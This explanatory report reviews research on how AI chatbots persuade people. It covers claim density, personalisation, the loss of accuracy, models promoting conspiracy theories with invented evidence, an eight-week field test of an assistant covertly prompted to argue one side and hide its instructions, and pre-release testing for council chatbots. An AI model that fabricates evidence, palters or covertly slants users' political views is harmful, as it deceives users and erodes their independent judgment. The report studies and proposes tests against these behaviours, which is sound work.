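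The poor result for deep canvassing is surprising because human campaigners have used it successfully door to door. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their result applies only to AI models using the technique, perhaps because people find a machine's sympathy less convincing. Asking about someone's views also uses up turns, and the average conversation had only seven. The models seem to have followed their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 conversations for every strategy, and the assigned one scored highest on average, though no human checked the grades.

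### What the link between claims and persuasion shows

Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (uncertainty range 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its uncertainty range was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight prompts to compare.

The team also estimated how much of the difference between all their experimental conditions information density could explain. They compared three statistical models that predicted people's final opinions. In effect, the calculation was

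$$\text{share explained}=\frac{R^2_{\text{density}}-R^2_{\text{base}}}{R^2_{\text{full}}-R^2_{\text{base}}}.$$

R² is the fraction of the variation in final opinions that a statistical model accounts for. The base model used each person's first opinion and which study they were in. The density model added the number of claims expected in the person's condition, and the full model then added a direct prediction of opinion change in that condition. Comparing the R² of these three models shows that the expected number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation produced by the choice of language model, prompt and training across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. That variation is a small part of the variation between people.

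The researchers assigned prompts at random, so the increases in both claims and persuasion can be attributed to the information prompt. They didn't randomly assign the number of claims, so they can't tell whether the extra claims caused the extra persuasion. The prompt also asked for analogies, named studies and answers to common misconceptions, any of which might persuade people without adding claims. The length of the responses could also explain the added persuasion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which prompts for different persuasive styles also changed how much a model wrote.

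Several results from the later contest with human experts support the information explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues considered the numbers of claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion. It also predicted which human persuaders did well, and after adjusting for it, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically significant. Confident language didn't explain the AI's lead, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than people did.

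The speed and length limits in that contest come closest to a direct test of whether the number of claims affects persuasion. They cut the AI's claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points out of 100. But ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood also fell, by 6 to 7 points, so the limits changed more than the number of claims.

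The effect sizes suggest that persuasion doesn't rise by a fixed amount with each claim. The limits removed about 25 claims, so each claim was worth at most 0.17 points, little more than half the earlier slope. In the third UK study, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt and 2.8 more points of persuasion, or 0.16 points per claim. One likely reason is diminishing returns, since the thirtieth fact about a car charge probably adds less than the third.

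The subject of the claims also matters. In the third study, the norms prompt led to almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 points less persuasive. Perhaps hearing that her neighbours support the charge gives a resident little reason to support it herself.

The reward model's success is harder to explain by counting claims. Selecting replies with it made open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned rose by 3.3 points, which would account for about 1.3 points of the gain at the studies' slope of 0.40 per rating point. The reward model may have selected replies with more useful facts rather than a greater number of facts. But people may also say they learned a lot because they were persuaded,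 which weakens this evidence.

If extra claims do persuade people, they could do so in different ways. Hackenburg's team suggest that each claim might add a little, that a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or that people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. They also suggest that long, fast messages could leave people less time to think of objections. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effects kept at least as large a share of their initial size as the human persuaders' did.

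These differences matter for distinguishing persuasion from manipulation. A resident who changes her mind because one of thirty facts answers her worry about buses has responded to a reason, but if she changes it because thirty facts look impressive, the model has exploited a mental shortcut. An experiment could help separate the two by keeping the number of claims constant and replacing the relevant ones with trivia.

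Models can also persuade when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Within 11 days of each event, they recruited Americans who suspected a conspiracy (472 after the first and 1,042 after the second). A conversation with a model that argued against their theory lowered belief by about 7 points on a 0 to 100 scale compared with a chat about something unrelated. It also lowered belief by 5.6 to 6.5 points more than a written list of the known facts did.

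Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on facts and reasoning than it had in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged people to be cautious while evidence was scarce, asked them to examine their reasons and directed them to credible sources. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they can't say which ones worked. But the weak result for the fact list suggests that information helps more when a model can use it to answer a person's own doubts.

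### Personalisation

If it helps to fit an argument to a person's doubts, giving the model data about that person should help too. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by putting the participant's first rating and reasons in the prompt, by fine-tuning models on conversations that included personal data, and by giving such data to the reward model. In the second and third studies, the data also included age, education, party and trust in AI.

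On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of about 8.5. That is less than a fifth of what the information prompt added. The largest gains, about 0.9 points, came when the reward model used personal data to choose among an open model's replies. Personal data may therefore help more in choosing replies than in writing them, although the corresponding gain for commercial models was only 0.35 points and could have been due to chance.

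Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger advantage in a trial of online debates. GPT-4 was considerably more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal details about the person it was debating.

Part of the gap comes from what each study compared. The large advantage in Salvi's trial was over human debaters, so it includes anything else GPT-4 did better, such as writing more. Hackenburg's 0.43 points is the difference between AI conversations with and without personal data, which isolates the effect of the data. The studies also used different units. Salvi's team reported a change in the odds of greater agreement, and a large change in odds can correspond to a small movement on a 0 to 100 scale.

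Sample size may explain some of the rest. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in Hackenburg's studies, a trial would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 points. A much smaller trial would usually miss that effect, and any statistically significant result would probably be an overestimate.

People also reveal personal information during a conversation, so the model can adapt its arguments without a separate profile. If a cleaner writes that she drives to work before the first bus, the model can answer that specific objection, and data on her age and party may add little. A single message can't adapt to what the reader says, so data about the reader could matter more there.

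### How accuracy changes

Across the three UK studies, 81% of the models' claims counted as accurate, but accuracy varied widely between models and prompts. The table shows results from the third study, first for the other seven prompts combined and then for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
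| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The information prompt made every model more persuasive and less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, even though the prompt asked for evidence and specific studies. One plausible reason is that a model asked to keep supplying new facts runs out of well-established ones and starts to include doubtful or invented ones.

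Models that made more claims were not always more persuasive. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made more claims than any other model, and over half of them were inaccurate. It was still less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made about 13 fewer.

Training for persuasion had mixed effects on accuracy. In the open models, selecting replies with the reward model raised persuasiveness but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The reward model was not trained to reward accuracy, so it could score a convincing reply highly even if it contained a false claim. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised accuracy by 4.89 points but barely changed persuasiveness. In the commercial models of the third study, selecting replies with the reward model raised persuasion by 0.80 points with no detectable loss of accuracy.

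A model can therefore become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with about 1.8 points more persuasion and 5 percentage points more accurate claims. The loss of accuracy seems to come from particular prompts and training choices, which developers can change.

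Combining the most persuasive choices made the problem worse. For the 500 conversations that the team expected to be most persuasive, they estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, 30.0% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these figures gives approximate totals:

$$22.5\times0.300\approx6.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad5.6\times0.160\approx0.9.$$

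A person in one of the most persuasive conversations would therefore hear nearly seven false claims instead of about one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five. This helps explain why such a conversation can seem informative and still leave someone with several false beliefs.

These counts miss some fabrications. The storytelling prompt told models to describe someone they "spoke to recently" online, and the models presumably had to make that person up. A fact-checker can't verify a story about an unnamed person, such as a commuter who came to love the car charge.

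Participants were poor at noticing errors. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy these systems than on their audiences.

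### Are the false claims what persuades?

Persuasive models might be less accurate because false claims persuade better than true ones, or because the models persuade by making many claims, which produces more errors. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation.

They tested it by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points. The model's persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence about how false claims affect persuasion, because the instruction added only about one false claim in every 40.

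The team also compared average opinion change across their conditions, using the total number of claims (N) and the number of inaccurate ones (F). In the third study, the fitted relationship was

$$\text{opinion change}=\text{constant}+0.31N-0.30F.$$

An accurate claim raises N by one, so it is associated with a gain of 0.31 points. An inaccurate claim raises both N and F by one, so it is associated with a gain of only 0.01 points. Inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion in any of the studies once the team had adjusted for the total number of claims. The result was somewhat different in the contest with human experts, where accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion.

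Neither analysis suggests that false claims have a special advantage, but their results differ on whether false claims persuade people at all. The equation can't settle this because the researchers didn't randomly assign accuracy. A model such as Grok-3 may be both inaccurate and less persuasive for reasons unrelated to its errors. Experiments in which models argue for a false conclusion are a more direct test.

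### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Of these theories, 91% were rated false in fact-checking. The researchers randomly assigned each person to talk with a model that argued either for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence.

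| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Without an accuracy instruction, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it rebutted them. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, because the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. People rated its arguments for conspiracies stronger and more informative than those against them. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99.

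No control group talked about something unrelated, so these figures are changes from people's first answers. The researchers justify this by citing earlier experiments in which belief hardly changed in such groups. Although the averages don't show it, large shifts towards the truth were more common in the first experiment, where 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

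In the third experiment, the prompt required the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments and no longer allowed it to invent evidence. This change cut the rise in conspiracy belief by roughly two-thirds compared with the standard version, while arguments against conspiracies remained about as effective as before. The share of clearly false claims in arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

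The instruction worked partly by making the model change sides. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't do so, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, it kept about 64% of the standard version's effect, or roughly 7.6 points. These figures roughly reproduce the overall result:

$$0.852\times7.6-0.148\times14.4\approx4.3.$$

Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply with the instruction to promote a theory. By this rough calculation, though, nearly half came from weaker persuasion in the conversations where it did. Both causes matter to a developer, since a model that always complied would still have raised belief by more than 7 points while trying to be accurate.

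The third experiment was exploratory, and its comparison with the second isn't randomised. The researchers recruited the samples separately, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. The result is still credible because the accuracy instruction made the model less persuasive only when it argued for a conspiracy theory. A difference between the samples would have to explain why participants in the third experiment were harder to convince of a conspiracy theory but no harder to talk out of one.

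A fourth experiment tested newer models with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | False claims when told to promote it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a developer can train a capable model to resist such instructions. Among the models that mostly complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect. That fits the view that making more false claims doesn't make a model more persuasive, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. Grok and Gemini also persuaded people, even though most of their supporting claims were false.

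Changing someone's belief did not always change what they would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting it with Claude or Grok raised that share by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when their reputation is involved.

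In the first experiment, after a model had argued for a theory, a second conversation corrected the false claims and lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, from a model that had the whole transcript, and after the researchers had told people that the first model might have misled them. Someone misled by a campaign's chatbot would probably get none of this help.

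### Adding accuracy to the reward

An accuracy instruction depends on the model following it. A developer who uses best-of-k selection can instead include accuracy in the score, so that the system sends the reply

$$y^{*}=\underset{y}{\arg\max}\;\big[r(h,y)-\lambda f(y)\big].$$

As before, r(h, y) is the predicted opinion change from reply y after conversation h. Here f(y) is the number of false claims in the reply, and λ is the penalty for each one. When λ is zero, this is ordinary selection for persuasion.

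Suppose an advocate for the car charge writes three drafts. The only true claims in them are the 12% fall in traffic and the plan to spend the money on buses.

- **Draft A:** "Every city with a charge has halved its traffic, and asthma cases fell by a third."
- **Draft B:** "Traffic fell by 12% in the trial, and the money will pay for buses."
- **Draft C:** "Traffic fell by 12% in the trial, but people without a good bus service would pay more."

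| Draft | Predicted opinion change | False claims | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without a penalty, the system sends draft A. It switches to draft B once λ exceeds 0.1, because A is 0.2 points more persuasive and contains two false claims. If the fact-checker caught only one, λ would have to exceed 0.2. The penalty should apply to the number of false claims rather than their share, because a model could reduce the share by adding trivial true statements. The model could still avoid the penalty by making claims too vague to check, so a developer would need to look for vague claims too.

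This system never sends draft C, however large the penalty, because draft B is equally accurate and more persuasive. B persuades more because it leaves out the people who would lose. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracies raised belief even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Costello and colleagues call using true statements to mislead "paltering".

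A developer could penalize a model for leaving out important facts, but a fact-checker can't find an omission by checking the sentences in a reply. Someone must first decide what a fair account of the car charge has to include, and that standard would suit a model that explains the charge for a council better than one that openly argues for one side.

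## How often persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

Most persuasion experiments pay people to have a political conversation, so almost everyone in the treatment group has one. Outside a survey, few people do. The average change of opinion in a population is roughly

$$\text{average change}=\text{share of people reached}\times\text{average effect on those reached}.$$

### The cost of getting a conversation

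In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A voter must receive a message before they can accept it. Most research on chatbots had measured only acceptance, so the team tried to estimate both.

The researchers began with two survey experiments involving more than 10,000 participants. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. Claude and a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the second, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign adverts on three issues.

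The team then paid to recruit people for conversations in three ways.

| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

They calculated the last column by dividing the cost of a conversation by 0.05, assuming that every conversation would have the lasting 5-point effect from the first survey experiment. They estimated that it costs $100 to persuade a voter with YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip.

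Chatbots look cheaper, but two assumptions favour them. The team assumed that a conversation would work as well outside a survey as inside one, although their transcripts suggested that survey participants were easier to engage than people who came through Meta. They also assumed that an advert would keep only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts gave them. The median expert said 14%. At 5 cents per viewing, that figure gives

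$$\frac{\$0.05}{0.14\times0.05}\approx\$7$$

per persuaded voter, which would make adverts far cheaper than chatbots.

It is also hard to get people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. In their later benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that newer chatbots persuade better than campaign adverts. This raises the number of votes per conversation but has no effect on the 99% of people who ignore the invitation.

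### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company with a popular assistant doesn't have to recruit an audience, because people already use the assistant for other things. Grok's insertions about South Africa in May 2025 were a crude example of how a company could use that access, and Velez and colleagues tested a subtler version.

The team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The team built an assistant with web search, file uploads, voice and other features of commercial chatbots. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user chose, Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks with it, such as planning trips, and their trust in it rose slightly. On 4 August 2026, the team randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups.

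The system prompt for the 1,422 people in the covert group told the assistant to argue against their view of universal basic income. It had to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, then make the case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but after eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in survey experiments. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

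Velez's team chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday topics lead to it. Even so, openings were scarce. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of live conversations, compared with 23% to 30% when the team replayed opening messages from earlier conversations.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention. The team therefore gave all three groups an economic news story in their daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Without the new features, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

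| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Movement on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert figures include the 40% who never saw a mention. The effect of 0.034 is only just distinguishable from zero (uncertainty range 0 to 0.069). The one-point shift in votes has a range of −1.6 to 3.7. Weekly single-question surveys showed no detectable effect at any point in the eight weeks.

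### Why the covert effect was so small

Rare exposure is only part of the explanation. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% partly because some mentions didn't argue for that side.) If hearing the argument this way had been as persuasive as the overt conversation, the effect would have been

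$$0.51\times0.36\approx0.18.$$

The observed effect was less than a fifth of that. Velez and colleagues divided it by the 51-point difference in exposure and estimated that the covert argument moved the people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations. The rarity of the mentions therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and their weakness cut it by a further factor of about five. The 0.068 estimate assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side.

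The mentions were weak mainly because they were brief. A remark about basic income during a chat about rent gives a person much less to think about than a conversation devoted to the subject. Timing probably contributed too, since the team measured the overt effect immediately, while a covert mention could have come weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect. But the team didn't choose those people at random, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

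Having more persuasive conversations didn't seem to shift people's opinions further. The team used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would offer. The third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their opinions moved no more than those of the lowest third.

The models could persuade people about basic income. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one conversation in which the model gave counter-arguments moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

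A side experiment in July tested the effect of a hidden slant when the subject was certain to come up. The team paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Through the system prompt, they instructed it to argue to some participants that social media benefits mental health, and to give others a balanced account. In both cases, they also instructed it to keep its instructions secret. People who used the slanted version ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than people who used the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine weeks.

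That immediate effect is five times as large as the covert effect on basic income, and it was measured against a balanced model, a comparison most studies of unintended influence lack. The evidence is still exploratory because the team did not preregister the experiment and most of the movement came from two of the five questions.

### What users noticed

The covert group was slightly more likely than the ordinary group to think the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it was biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. These differences were only just significant after the team corrected for the number of questions. The overt conversation raised the sense of being persuaded far more, by 1.55 standard deviations.

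Neither the covert group's trust in the assistant nor the number of messages they sent fell detectably. But their pay depended on using the assistant, so an irritated participant had a reason to continue that an ordinary customer would not have.

Velez and colleagues conclude that if a company trying to persuade users covertly raised politics more often or argued harder, users would be more likely to notice and leave. This reasoning applies to political remarks inserted into unrelated conversations, but it is less reassuring about a slant that users can't easily see, such as regularly citing sources from one side.

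### Limits of the field experiment

The main limitation is that the team used only a prompt, with no post-training for persuasion. The largest gain from such training in the UK studies was 51%. A gain of that size would raise the covert effect to about 0.05 standard deviations, which is still small.

However, that calculation assumes training would only make the same brief remarks more convincing. Experiments have shown that fine-tuning on a small dataset can shift a model's answers across many topics. A company could train an assistant to lean one way whenever it discusses money or work, without naming basic income. That lean could reach people in many more conversations than the 3.4% in the experiment. Nobody has measured the effect of such a lean over months of ordinary use. A lean across many topics would also give auditors more answers in which to find the bias.

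Some aspects of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Basic income is unfamiliar to many people, while opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate are harder to change. The payments and the added features also created opportunities to persuade that ordinary use might not. Other aspects made persuasion harder. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material, the instruction was deliberately restrained, and four weeks is a short time to build trust.

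The sample was also somewhat more Democratic and politically engaged than registered voters. The team had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. As a result, there is no evidence on whether the effect lasted.

### What people ask chatbots about politics

A chatbot is most likely to persuade when the user raises politics first. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 American conversations with Claude over one week in late September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day.

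| Subject | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | over 5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | – |

The share of conversations about elections grew about tenfold in under six weeks. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reported that election-related activity made up under 0.5% of overall use that year and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. The 2024 figures also cover businesses that built on Claude, so they are not directly comparable.

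Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of another Anthropic dataset, describes the same pattern. The 0.01% figure for requests for a recommendation is a rough estimate, because the September sample would have contained only about 25 of them.

Political content can appear in a small share of conversations and still reach a large share of people. In Velez's experiment, the assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, but 60% of the group saw a mention. Similarly, a resident who has 200 conversations with a chatbot in the autumn and asks about her ballot in one of them has received advice on how to vote, even though that conversation is only 0.5% of her total.

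News reports from the midterms describe chatbots giving voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised a Los Angeles voter to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over city council member Nithya Raman. McQue (2026) reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong. She cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. These reports can't show how often voters follow the advice.

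According to Anthropic, people were much more likely to ask for help with a choice in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters may have little other information about those contests, and the largest shifts in the election experiments were on a ballot measure about psychedelics. A reader commenting on the Free Systems analysis suggested that because people tend to ask about subjects on which they are unsure, an answer they seek out may shift their opinions more than the same information shown to them unasked. This is plausible but untested in the field. If it is right, requests for advice could matter more than their rarity would lead one to expect.

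### Campaigns that text back

Some campaigns start the conversation themselves. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person usually writes the first text to a voter, and a language model takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half its target of 100 campaigns by July 2026. Its chief executive told NPR that the model replies within 30 seconds in any language.

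Kathryn Watson reports in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that the models campaigns use to text voters record what those voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", used one because he wanted more voters to feel that his campaign was listening.

The most detailed figures come from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another company in this business. He said the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. He also said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that, of those, 10% to 20% exchange ten or more texts.

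If each of the 2.5 million texts had gone to a different person, a reply rate of 5% to 10% would mean 125,000 to 250,000 replies, far more than the number of conversations he gave. The company may have texted the same people several times, or may not count a reply such as "stop" as a conversation. If 10% to 20% of the conversations were long, the texts produced 2,000 to 6,000 long conversations.

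These figures come from a seller, and they measure replies rather than changes of opinion. A voter who exchanges ten texts with a candidate's chatbot may have supported the candidate already. If one in ten long conversations won over a voter, as in the most successful election experiments, the total would be 200 to 600 votes. A campaign could estimate the actual effect by leaving a random tenth of its phone list uncontacted and later polling both groups. None of the sellers or campaigns in these reports offer such a comparison.

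People in the industry also disagree about whether the method is worth using. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, told NPR that he considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive groups, fears that a chatbot will give false information or that someone will provoke it into saying something horrific in a candidate's voice. Both sell competing services, though that doesn't invalidate their concerns.

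### The dispute over real-world influence

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. The best evidence for his view is the field experiment, in which covert persuasion barely moved opinion even though the assistant was familiar, the topic was favourable and the experiment lasted eight weeks. Velez and colleagues add that the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

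Those who are more worried point out that elections can be very close. Suppose 49.8% of voters favour the car charge in the referendum, and 30% of voters use the same assistant, which covertly supports the charge. A shift of one percentage point towards the charge among its users would add 0.3 points to the total, and the charge would pass with 50.1%. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in such a close contest. But the company would need a real effect of one point in its chosen direction, no comparable push from the other side and weeks without discovery.

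Opposing efforts may not cancel out if one side adopts AI first. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that Republicans would use AI much more than Democrats and that even partial success could give them a systematic advantage. Experts who spoke to NPR in 2026 agreed that Republicans were adopting it faster, but nobody has measured the predicted advantage.

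The sceptics are probably right about general assistants as people used them in 2026, at least for persuasion through a hidden prompt. Their argument is less reliable as a forecast, because people's exposure can change. Claude users talked about elections far more on Election Day than in September, and a conversation just before a vote leaves little time for its effect to fade. Velez's experiment ended five weeks before the midterms, so it missed the period when voters were most likely to bring up the election themselves.

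### Services built for political conversation

The more worrying view in this dispute applies to a dedicated civic dialogue service, at least for its own users. People open a council's chatbot about the car charge because they want to discuss the charge. The chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject or fit its case into two sentences, so most of the limits on the covert assistant don't apply. Every user has a political conversation, as participants do in experiments that assign them one.

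The size of the effect is less certain. An advocate that openly argues one side might shift opinion almost as much as in those experiments, although people who choose to use it may hold firmer views than paid participants. For a supposedly balanced explainer with a hidden slant, the social media experiment is a closer guide than the overt conversation about basic income, because participants in the social media experiment discussed an assigned topic with an assistant that didn't disclose its aim.

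Applying both covert effects to the car charge shows the trade-off between reach and persuasiveness. Suppose residents' opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, 5% of residents use a slanted council chatbot, and 25% use a general assistant that sometimes slips in a remark about the charge.

| | Effect per user (points) | Share of residents | Change in the city's average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
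| Slanted council chatbot | 0.17 × 25 ≈ 4.3 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Covert general assistant | 0.034 × 25 ≈ 0.9 | 25% | 0.2 |

The two would move the city's average opinion equally. But the opinion of each person who used the council's service would move five times as far, after they came to it for help understanding the question.

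## Safeguards: testing, disclosure, company rules and law

A council can test whether its chatbot pushes residents towards one side before any of them use it. The council needs to run an experiment like those in the persuasion studies and decide, before seeing the results, how much opinion shift it will accept.

### A test before release

Suppose the council has built an explainer meant to give both sides of the car charge and several other local issues. A sound test of it would have six steps.

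1. Before collecting any data, write down the largest shift in opinion and the largest share of inaccurate claims that the council will accept. In this example, the limit on opinion shift is 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale.
2. Ask participants for their opinion on an issue, then randomly assign each of them to one of three groups. One group discusses the issue with the explainer. Another, the active control, talks with the same model about cooking. The remaining group reads a short briefing that both supporters and opponents of the policy have approved as fair.
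3. Cover both sides of each issue. Recruit supporters and opponents, and word half of the survey questions in favour of the policy and half against it, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. If the model is an advocate, randomly assign the side it argues, whatever the participant thinks.
4. Extract the checkable claims from the transcripts and rate their accuracy. Human fact-checkers should review a sample that includes the worst conversations. They should also compare the explainer's answers with a list of the main arguments, written in advance, to catch omissions.
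5. Ask for opinions again straight after the conversation and a month later.
6. Release the explainer only if it stays within the limits, and repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the source documents change.

The council should apply its limit to the difference between the explainer's effect on opinion and the briefing's, because fair information can change minds too. Limiting opinion shift makes little sense for an open advocate, whose job is to persuade, but limiting inaccurate claims still makes sense.

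### How many people the test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of opinions. Figures from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, imply a standard deviation of about 25 points. Detecting a 2-point shift would then take 15.7 × 625 / 4, or about 2,450 people per group. Adjusting for each person's first answer makes the test much cheaper. If it reduces the unexplained spread to 15 points, as in Hackenburg's studies, 880 people per group are enough.

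Failing to detect a shift doesn't show that the explainer is safe, because with 50 people per group even a badly slanted model would often pass. The council should instead require the entire 90% uncertainty range to fall within its limit, between −2 and +2 points. This test would need about 960 people per group to give an explainer with no slant an 80% chance of passing. At that size, an explainer with a true slant of one point would fail more than half the time, which a cautious council might welcome.

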